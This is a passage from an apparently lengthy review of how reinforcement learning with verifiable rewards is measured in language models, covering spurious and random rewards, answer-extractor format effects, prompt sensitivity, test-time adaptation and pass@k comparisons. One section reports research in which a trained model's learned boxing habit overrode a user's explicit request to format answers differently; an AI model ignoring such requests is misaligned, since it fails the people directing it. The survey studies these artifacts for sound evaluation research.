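| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
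| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 3.3 → 12.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 84.9 → 84.2 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |

The first five rows show gains of 13 to 22 points on MATH-500, far too large to be noise. Reinforcement learning added much less to the distilled model, which had already learned to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer. This difference is consistent with the base models gaining a lot from learning the format. But imitation may already have taught the distilled model most of what reinforcement learning would have added, and its MATH-500 score left little room to rise.

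The standardized test seems to have failed for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's SimpleRL-Zoo version scored 12.0% on MATH-500 in this test, but 74.4% on GSM8K in Zeng and colleagues' own evaluation. MATH-500 is harder, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Zeng and colleagues trained this model with the simple prompt, and Hochlehnert and colleagues probably tested it with a chat template, so the shared procedure may have introduced the kind of prompt problem it was supposed to remove.

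Hochlehnert and colleagues' advice on prompts applies mainly to tuned models. They compared the bare question, the model's chat template alone, and the template with instructions to reason in steps and end with a boxed answer. The tuned models did best with the template and instructions, and consistently worse on bare questions. The researchers note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may behave the opposite way, but they don't recommend a way to choose a base model's prompt.

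Other settings also changed scores by as much as many papers' claimed improvements. Changing only the random seed moved some AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. Across the three benchmarks tested, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running OpenRS-1.5B on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe differences between evaluation programs as generally 1 to 2 points, but one of the two models in that comparison scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

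Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several trained models with 32 samples per problem and the same answer checker. Open-RS3's AIME 2024 score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' 29.7%. STILL-3, another model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. But an Nvidia Nemotron model scored 6 points higher on AMC than reported. Some reported figures used other metrics or decoding settings, so Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence of sensitivity to the test, not as exact corrections.

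They propose that every such paper test both models with the same number of samples, show accuracy as that number grows, and use at least three seeds. They also want papers to report how many questions each model left unanswered and how accurate it was on the questions both answered. In their example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492 factual questions, while a reinforcement-trained 32B model left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. A version trained only by imitation left 76 unanswered, so most of the reduction did not require reinforcement learning. A missing answer on a factual test may also be a sensible refusal, which is rarely the case on arithmetic problems.

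### Why random rewards raised scores at all

Better baselines shrink the gains in *Spurious Rewards* but do not explain why training on random rewards changed the model so much. Shao and colleagues gave each output a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Rewarding mostly correct outputs would not explain the change, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so penalizes the outputs that received 0. Those would be mostly correct too, and the two effects would cancel on average.

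Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code, which appeared in 65% of its MATH-500 outputs even though the model could not run the code and had to predict the results itself. Outputs with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with random or other spurious rewards, the model used code in about 90% of outputs or more. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model reasoned worse in code.

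The other part explains how random rewards could make a common habit more common. In each round of updates, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability higher once it has risen 20% above its old value, a limit called clipping. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but for one that starts at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally, but clipping cuts off the upward pushes only for rare tokens, so the model drifts toward what it already did most often. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards gave no improvement on average, although a few runs reached high scores by chance.

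The reward for boxed answers comes closest to producing a pure format gain, because it ignores whether the answer is correct. With Qwen's default prompt, 78.9% of the base model's outputs were readable. If the rest had been readable and as accurate as these, the score would have been 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. The measured gain after 300 steps was 13.8 points.

The close match may be a coincidence, because the same run had reached 71.4% after 150 steps, which readability alone could not explain. By then the model had 110 more correct answers than at the start, about 83 of them on problems where it had switched from ordinary language to code. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding boxed answers only if they contained no Python, and the gain disappeared. This supports their explanation but does not rule out a format gain, because forbidding the model's better method could have lost about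 as many correct answers as the extra readable answers added.

The effect was far weaker elsewhere. Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the tested models, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the main explanation and warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability.

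### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Gupta and Joshi (2026) considered the question still open in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward programs covering studies published up to September 2026. They list three competing explanations: clipping, leaked benchmarks, and the strength of the starting model. For the third, they cite work that found the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal and observed gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, or how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs.

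The claim that benchmarks leaked rests partly on Wu and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the memorized answers to particular layers of the model, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A model that had only learned to handle its template would produce the same pattern.

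Oertell, Zhan and colleagues describe the original result as specific to certain models and settings, such as Qwen base models with a chat template, and emphasize the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several surprising claims, including that training on one example works and that training tolerates inaccurate rewards. Many of these results appeared only when the base model already had a high pass@k on the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that new papers include random and format-only rewards as baselines, test more than one model family, and use benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected.

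## Reading the same outputs with two answer extractors

The audit of seven papers could not determine whether a better test would also raise the trained models' scores, because it had only published figures. Anyone who has both models' outputs can answer part of that question with little compute by scoring the same text again with a different answer extractor. Lyu did this in October 2026 with models their developers had already released. The prompts, decoding and outputs stay the same, so any change in a score must come from the extractor.

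### Splitting a reported gain

Lyu compares two kinds of extractor. The first kind is copied from public evaluation or training code, and the gain it gives for a trained model over its base model is the reported gain. The second is a single fixed extractor that accepts an answer stated either in a box or in the text. For one pair of models, one benchmark and one prompt:

reported gain = acc(trained, public) − acc(base, public)

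fixed gain = acc(trained, fixed) − acc(base, fixed)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

Here acc(base, public) is the base model's accuracy according to the public extractor, and so on. Rearranging the terms shows what the format gain measures:

format gain = [acc(base, fixed) − acc(base, public)] − [acc(trained, fixed) − acc(trained, public)]

Each bracket is the credit a model loses when the public extractor replaces the fixed one. The format gain is positive if the base model loses more.

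In Lyu's main example, Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor each answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions, with a prompt that asked for a boxed letter. With an extractor that reads only boxes, the reported gain is 30.6 points. The fixed extractor scores the base model at 78.4% and the trained model at 88.2%, a gain of 9.8 points. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Other extractors give different results for the same 1,000 outputs.

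| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, then an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high, because the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. Language models that read the outputs for a sample of 80 questions scored both models at 90.0%. If Qwen2.5-Math's extractor were used as the fixed one, the format share in this example would be 97%.

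### Models, prompts and extractors

Lyu accepted only pairs in which the developer had applied reinforcement learning directly to a named public base model. The main study used seven pairs, from SimpleRL-Zoo, its predecessor SimpleRL-Zero, and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Because the models were trained mainly on mathematics, Lyu counts MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, as out of domain.

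Lyu used two prompts. The boxed prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step and give a single letter in a box, and the plain prompt omits that instruction. Lyu placed both inside the model's chat template if it had one. The default system message in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's template also includes an instruction to box the answer, so even the plain prompt contained one boxing instruction for that model.

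The fixed extractor looks for a boxed letter first, then for phrases such as "the answer is B" or "Answer: B", then for a line with only a letter, and finally for "option B" or "choice B". It searches the whole output for each pattern in that order, stops at the first pattern that matches, and takes the last match.

A comparison is one pair of models on one benchmark with one prompt, scored by one public extractor. Lyu pooled only comparisons that met two conditions. The reported gain had to be clearly positive, with the lower end of its 95% interval at 2 points or more. The fixed extractor also had to find answers in at least half of each model's outputs, and the two models' rates could differ by at most 20 points. The pooled format share is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, so a comparison with a tiny reported gain cannot dominate it.

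### The out-of-domain result

Forty-six out-of-domain multiple-choice comparisons met both conditions. They came from four pairs: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of two SimpleRL successors, and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with one each. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%). It was 79% with the boxed prompt and 86% with the plain one, so asking for a boxed answer removed only a little of the difference between extractors.

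Across the 46 comparisons, 89% of the summed reported gain comes from those with the MATH code and Open-Reasoner-Zero extractors, which use the same rule, and 98.5% comes from the three Qwen pairs. The 82% therefore mostly describes the effect of applying a box-only rule to the outputs of two Qwen base models and their successors. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, gave a format share of 56% on its nine comparisons.

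Requiring a clearly positive reported gain also raises the share, because a large format gain helps a comparison qualify. Lyu's alternative includes every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain, and it gives a share of 75%. Many of the added comparisons have negative reported gains, so a mismatch between model and extractor can make training look harmful as well as helpful.

To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the outputs and a third settle their disagreements. They were given the question, the options and one output, but not the correct answer or which model had written the output. When the fixed extractor found a letter, their reading matched it 98.6% of the time. When it found nothing, they found the correct letter in 52% of the trained models' outputs and 39% of the base models'. Counting those answers lowers the format share to 77%, with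 an interval of 70% to 85%. The sample is too small to show whether that differs from 82%.

All three readers were Claude models, and no person checked their readings. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that extractors based on language models make systematic errors, while rule-based ones often underestimate models on multiple-choice questions. But errors that affect both models equally would cancel out of a gain, so the readers would distort the 77% only if they misread one model's outputs more often than the other's.

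### How the answers moved into the box

The base models usually stated their answers in the text, while the trained models more often boxed them. Among out-of-domain multiple-choice outputs whose answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Truncation does not explain the difference, because on questions where neither model reached the token limit, 34.7% of the base models' outputs and 81.9% of the trained models' contained a box.

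Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar change inside a model. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and tracked its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into features that people can interpret. Training mostly strengthened features tied to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. After training on GSM8K, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 13 points when only answers in the trained format counted, but by 3 points when answers in any format counted. After another 2,000 steps, the format-independent score in their mathematics tests had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach more than format, even though format dominated early on.

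Putting answers in a box raises a model's score only if the extractor looks for boxes. Simple-evals' extractor gave the trained model exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 out-of-domain comparisons that the fixed extractor could read. Across all 112 combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured by public extractors on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points. Part of that spread comes from using simple-evals' extractors with prompts that contain no instruction to write an "Answer:" line. Without them, the median is just under 10 points.

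The habit can also override a direct request. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to write them after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model had put an answer after the hash signs in 95% of outputs. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, almost always because the model only boxed its answer. In the fifth, it rose slightly.

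Differences between scoring methods can also look like sensitivity to the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models with 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts when it was scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, but only 0.5 points when a language model judged its written answers. With the judge, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. Unlike Lyu's, this comparison did not score the same outputs twice, because option probabilities and written answers are different measurements. On MATH, where a rule-based program compared written answers carefully, rankings were already stable.

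### Little format gain in mathematics

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain almost disappeared for extractors that read only boxes. Over eight comparisons, the reported gains added up to 77.8 points, and the gains measured with the fixed extractor added up to 76.8. The base and trained models both boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so training barely changed the share that these extractors could read. Three other public extractors gave gains about 21% to 27% smaller than the fixed extractor's. Two of them take the last number anywhere in the output, and the third does so if it finds neither a box nor "the answer is".

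Chang and colleagues found a large format gain in mathematics. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K to write its answer after "####". The measured gain was 64.3 points with a strict extractor that read only that position, but 4.6 points with a lenient one that fell back on the last number in the text. The format share would be 93% by Lyu's definition.

The two results are consistent because the format gain depends on how well the starting model already uses the format. The Qwen model rarely used the hash signs at first but already tended to box its answers. When Chang and colleagues requested and rewarded a box instead, the strict gain fell from 69.1 points to 6.9. For SmolLM2, a small model whose answers were initially hard to extract in either format, the two gains were about equal, at 29.6 and 30.6 points. Rewording the request for the hash signs also raised the untrained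 Qwen model's score from 11.1% to 54.4%, which left much less for training to gain.

Lenient extraction can also get the answer wrong, so Chang and colleagues had people judge 625 outputs as well. In all three settings they checked, the strict score rose by more than the share of answers that people judged correct. But the intervals for the human-judged gains were wide and all included zero, so the check could not show whether the answers had improved.

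Format learning may also be only the first stage of a longer run. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo* (2025) observes that its 7B base model mainly adapted to the answer extractor in the first steps of reinforcement learning, even though the reward included nothing for format. Consistent with this, the base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024 but only 37.4% on the far easier MATH-500, which suggests that the MATH-500 test missed many correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 56.4% and 93.6%. Xiaomi also tried teaching the format first with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. That model started ahead, but after about 500 steps it fell behind the one trained directly from the base model, so the directly trained model must have learned more than where to put its answers.

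Some of the mathematics gain in Lyu's study may not come from better reasoning, even though the format gain is near zero. Lyu used the models' chat templates, and a second extractor cannot correct for questions that a base model got wrong because of its template. The template may also explain some of the 4.0 points that remain on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

### A larger model, another prompt and a Llama model

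The main result did not hold for Qwen2.5-32B and its successor trained with DAPO. Over nine out-of-domain comparisons, the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Before generating the outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, this pair also differs from the SimpleRL pairs in training method and developer, so size may not be the reason.

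With the boxed prompt, the format share is low because the 32B base model boxed 99.2% of its answers, compared with 42.2% for the base models behind the main result, so an extractor that reads only boxes missed very little. With the plain prompt, the share is low partly by coincidence. The trained model boxed only 14.8% of its outputs, and those few answers produced gains of 10 to 12 points with the public extractor from the MATH code. The gains were about the same size with the fixed extractor, which read most of both models' outputs. A low format share therefore doesn't show that the public extractor read the outputs well.

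The result for the 32B pair also depends on the last step of Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation program, which searches the text for a letter if the main function has not returned one. Leaving out that step would raise the pair's format share from 2% to 44%.

In an earlier pilot, Lyu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on MMLU with a system message that replaced the default one and asked for a boxed letter. The gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same models and benchmark with the two main prompts. But the fixed extractor could read only 54.8% of the base model's outputs, compared with 75.8% of the trained model's, and accuracy on readable answers was 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained one. If training had changed only the readable share, the gain would still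 have been 11.7 points. Most of the 12.4 points therefore came from the trained model stating an answer more often, which Lyu's format share does not count as format. In the three-factor split of a score, both kinds of gain come from *a* and *r*, and *c* hardly changed.

The fixed extractor itself failed on Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 questions, measured accuracy fell by 19 points after training with the fixed extractor, did not change with the extractor from the MATH code, and rose by 5 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero's. SimpleRL-Zoo had trained this model with the simple prompt, which does not mention a box, and the model did not write a readable box before or after training, even when asked. After training, it stated its answers less often in the places that the fixed extractor searches. The share of readable outputs fell from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. Among the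 readable answers, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. The rule about readable outputs would have excluded this pair from the 82%, but a researcher who used the fixed extractor without that rule would have reported a large loss.

### Published gains beside the new readings

Lyu did not split any published gain. The prompts are Lyu's own, and among the public repositories, only Qwen2.5-Math's uses an extractor that looks for a box first on any of these three benchmarks, and only for part of MMLU. The same kind of error could still affect published results. Lyu surveyed 18 recent reasoning-model releases and found 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results. For 13 of them, the developers read the answers from generated text. For one, they used option probabilities, which rule out a format gain, and for the other three they did not explain their method.

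The next table compares the MMLU gains that Zeng and colleagues published for SimpleRL-Zoo with Lyu's readings of the same models. Gains are in points, and each pair gives the result with the boxed prompt first, then the plain prompt. An asterisk marks readings where the fixed extractor found too few answers, or found them at very different rates for the two models.

| Base model | Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | Box-only extractor | Fixed extractor | Published gain |
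|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −12.2 / −12.0 | +31.8 / +22.0 | +3.8 / +3.0 | +18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 / +2.2 | +28.4 / +44.8 | +5.8 / +3.0 | +8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | −4.6 / −8.2 | −2.8 / 0.0 | +1.0 / −12.2 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | −3.6 / +0.2 | +2.6 / 0.0 | +4.2* / −2.0 | +22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +3.4 / +0.8 | +1.6 / 0.0 | +0.8* / −0.2* | +9.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +4.6 / +0.8 | +40.4 / 0.0 | +25.0* / +7.4 | +47.1 |

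For all six models, the gains measured with either extractor that also reads the text are smaller than those SimpleRL-Zoo published. This is suggestive, but the published evaluation used other prompts, a longer output limit and probably different decoding. It also used a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, so an extractor that reads only boxes is unlikely to explain the published figures. In an outside evaluation, the General-Reasoner project measured a gain of 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro from Qwen2.5-7B to its successor. This is much closer to Lyu's fixed readings (+2.4 and −1.6) than to the box-only ones (+15.6 and +25.2).

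The training prompt may explain some of the differences between models in the box-only column. SimpleRL-Zoo trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with a prompt that didn't ask for a boxed answer, and both show almost no box-only gain. The three models with large box-only gains were all trained with the complex prompt, but so was DeepSeek-Math-7B, which gained little.

In the accuracies behind the first row, the choice of extractor mainly affects the base model's score. With the boxed prompt, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 53.6% with the fixed extractor and 24.0% with the box-only one, and its published score is 38.0%. The trained version scores 57.4% with the fixed extractor and 55.8% with the box-only one, and its published score is 56.6%.

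## Comparing models after adapting each one to the test

When a prompt misleads a base model, changing the answer extractor does not help. To remove this handicap too, an evaluator can train every model on the test's format before comparing them. Wang and Heckel (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-Math base models and their further-trained versions in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, and report that most of the further-trained models' advantage over the base models disappeared.

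### How the adaptation works

Earlier researchers had adapted models with supervised fine-tuning, but the results then depend on the examples they choose. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. They therefore used two rounds of GRPO instead, followed by the test:

1. The model practices on a single problem with a known answer, writing 32 outputs per step. For MATH-500, this is a random problem from the easiest level. The purpose is to teach the format of the task.
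2. The model practices on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It writes 32 outputs per question, and a program rewards those that agree with the most common answer. This round has 300 steps of four questions each.
3. The adapted model answers each question 32 times at temperature 0.6, and its score is the average accuracy.

The second round covers each MATH-500 problem about 2.4 times. AIME 2024 and 2025 together have only 60 problems, so the model trains on each one about 20 times.

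To check whether the models were just learning the test questions, Wang and Heckel adapted several of them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. Scores were only slightly lower on the unseen half. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set gives nearly the same score as training on its test set. Memorizing test questions is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

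### The gaps before and after adaptation

Before adaptation, the variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 27.1 points higher than the base model. After adaptation, the average gap was close to zero, and the base model beat several of the variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate a stronger model, kept its lead.

The original gap was probably smaller than 27 points. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, who had published two MATH-500 scores 18 points apart, one with the Qwen-Math template and one without. Wang and Heckel probably used the lower score, because adding 27 points to the higher one would put the average variant at an implausible 96%.

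Wang and Heckel also tested a Llama pair from Liu and colleagues. Its base model is the version of Llama-3.2-3B that had almost stopped solving problems after further pretraining on joined questions and answers. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Test | Base model | Trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Published scores | 0.6 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | After adaptation | 40.5 | 46.3 | 5.8 |
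| OlympiadBench | Published scores | 0.1 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| OlympiadBench | After adaptation | 9.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 |

The trained model still solves 14% more problems than the base model on MATH-500 and 31% more on OlympiadBench. Changing the labelled example moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's adapted MATH-500 score by less than 1 point, so the remaining 5.8-point gap is probably not just noise.

The published scores used a different prompt and different decoding, so the table cannot show how much of the change came from the adaptation. Some of the base model's 40-point rise might have come from the new prompt alone. The new test might also explain why the trained model's scores fell.

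### Whether adaptation teaches more than format

Adaptation changes the model's weights, and its second round is close to ordinary RLVR, with a majority vote replacing the answer key. It can therefore raise scores even when format is not a problem. Suppose a model always boxes an answer to the baker's problem, writing the correct 37 in 45% of outputs, 96 in 25%, and other numbers in the rest. The majority vote will usually pick 37, and training on it could raise the model's accuracy from 45% to nearly 100%. In the three-factor split of a score, *a* and *r* were already 1, so the whole gain is in *c*, the share of readable answers that are correct.

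In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the majority-vote round alone raised accuracy more than the one-problem round alone. This comparison does not separate learning the format from other improvements. If the model mainly lacked familiarity with the format, the one-problem round should have produced most of the gain, but the majority-vote round can also teach the format.

Scores from tests that did not change the models' weights suggest that adaptation does more than remove a disadvantage for the base model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Oat-Zero, one of the variants that Wang and Heckel adapted, Oat-Zero led by 15 points on MATH-500. Even against the base model's best bare-question score, 72.2%, its lead would be about 7 points. If adaptation nearly eliminates this lead, it probably gives the base model some of what Oat-Zero gained from training.

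Reinforcement learning can produce large gains that a model's starting score does not predict. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B scored 2.5% on synthetic grade-school arithmetic. Training with correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A score after such training is weak evidence of how well the model could have done before training with a better prompt.

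The majority vote can also reinforce a wrong answer. On a benchmark of clinical cases with four possible diagnoses, Wang and Heckel skipped the first round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its outputs. Other models improved substantially with both rounds; Gemma-3-1B, for example, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. Their results better support the narrower claim that much of what these training recipes add can also come from a short run of reinforcement learning with one known answer. This seriously challenges claims that a new recipe is better than others, but it does not show that the original gains came from learning the format.

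### Changing only the prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, tested the effect of prompt format without further training. They collected questions that a base model missed on its ordinary attempt but answered correctly at least once when sampled repeatedly. They counted how many of these the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly with its own prompt format and how many with the base model's prompt.

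| Benchmark | Questions | Solved with its own format | Solved with the base model's prompt | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 58 (46.4%) | 24 (19.2%) | 41% |
| DART-Math | 85 | 24 (28.2%) | 12 (14.1%) | 50% |

At least half of the trained model's success on these questions therefore depended on the prompt, but a substantial part did not. The estimates are imprecise because only 36 answers were correct with the shared prompt. Treating the results from the two prompts as independent samples gives 95% intervals of about 28% to 62% for GSM8K and 27% to 93% for DART-Math. The real intervals may be narrower, since the model answered the same questions with both prompts.

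Two biases affect the retained share in opposite directions. The shared prompt may hurt the trained model's performance, just as an unfamiliar template hurts a base model's, which would make the share too low. But the base model had just missed these questions and could sometimes solve them, so it would also get some right on a second attempt. Some of the 36 correct answers may therefore not be due to training, which would make the share too high.

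### Giving both models many attempts

Drawing many samples per problem also reduces the effect of format, because an occasional bad output then hardly matters. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared base and trained models on the same zero-shot prompts, with up to 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers left out worked examples because these might influence the base model's reasoning and confound the comparison. They found that the base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical outputs without examples, but also produced some well-formatted, correct ones when sampled enough times.

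The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern, as did Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

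| Source | Base model | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | Qwen2.5-7B, 150 training steps | MATH-500 | 34.5 → 74.4 | 96.2 → 97.2 (k = 256) |
| *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | Qwen2.5-7B, 450 training steps | Omni-MATH | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 (k = 256) |
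| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | DART-Math | 55.0 → 69.7 | 96.0 → 82.7 (k = 200) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DART-Math | 68.3 → 80.3 | 94.0 → 93.3 (k = 200) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 (k = 256) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 → 28.3 | 68.3 → 66.8 (k = 256) |

The choice of prompt cannot easily explain why the base models overtake their successors. With the prompt in the first row, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH-500 in one attempt, about half the score Wu and colleagues measured with bare questions. A better prompt would therefore probably help the base model overtake in fewer attempts. In Hu and colleagues' tests with no template, Qwen2.5-32B was within 2 points of its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on AIME 2024 after only eight attempts.

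A high pass@k could still come from lucky guesses, so the original comparison included a check of the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2026) argues that training also improves the quality of the reasoning, beginning early in a run. This is compatible with the base model solving as many problems, since it may use sound reasoning less often.

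Li and colleagues found that training fixed 85% to 92% of the problems that the base model had missed on its ordinary attempt but solved in more than 35% of samples. It generally fixed a smaller share of the missed problems that the model solved less often. A majority vote would also tend to favor answers that a model already gives often, so this fits with Wang and Heckel's finding that adapted base models catch up.

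### The exception of Mistral-Small-24B

Zeng and colleagues found no such crossing for Mistral-Small-24B. On the average of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, their trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model as k rose to 128. They concluded that training improved the model's basic reasoning ability. The studies that found a crossing did not test this model.

Prompts could account for part of the disagreement. Suppose a template randomly spoils some of a base model's outputs and leaves a share *u* usable, and that a usable output solves a given problem with a small probability *p*. Then

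pass@k = 1 − (1 − *u* × *p*)^k ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*u* × k)

so k attempts are worth only about *u* × k attempts with a better prompt. If *u* were 0.39, the readable share estimated earlier for this model on MMLU, 128 attempts would be worth about 50. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, doubling the attempts from 64 to 128 raised the score by 9 points. If Mistral's curve is about as steep, the template could cost it around 12 points, close to the smallest gap that Zeng and colleagues measured but far from the largest.

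However, *u* is probably much higher in mathematics, because the model's greedy zero-shot scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 were within 3 points of its few-shot scores. High-temperature sampling may have hurt the model more. Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for their 32-sample AIME averages, and if they did the same here, the base model may have scored lower than it would have at 0.6.

A real difference between the models is also plausible. During training, the share of Mistral's outputs that included self-checking or backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%, whereas outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and 32B often included them before training. The base model might also catch up with more than 128 attempts. The two benchmarks have only 70 problems in total, so a 13-point gap is about nine problems. Running the base model with several prompts, a lower temperature and more samples would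 resolve much of this uncertainty.

A larger comparison, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), found that reinforcement training slightly increased the number of problems models could solve. It compared 19 pairs of base and trained models, starting with eight answers per problem from each model. Many apparent differences disappeared with fresh samples, in which the base models solved 244 of the 448 problems that only the trained models had solved before. The trained models solved 162 of those problems again while the base models still failed, and the reverse happened on 70 problems, for a net gain of 92, or about five per pair. Most of the benefit of training came from finishing answers and solving problems more reliably.

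### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

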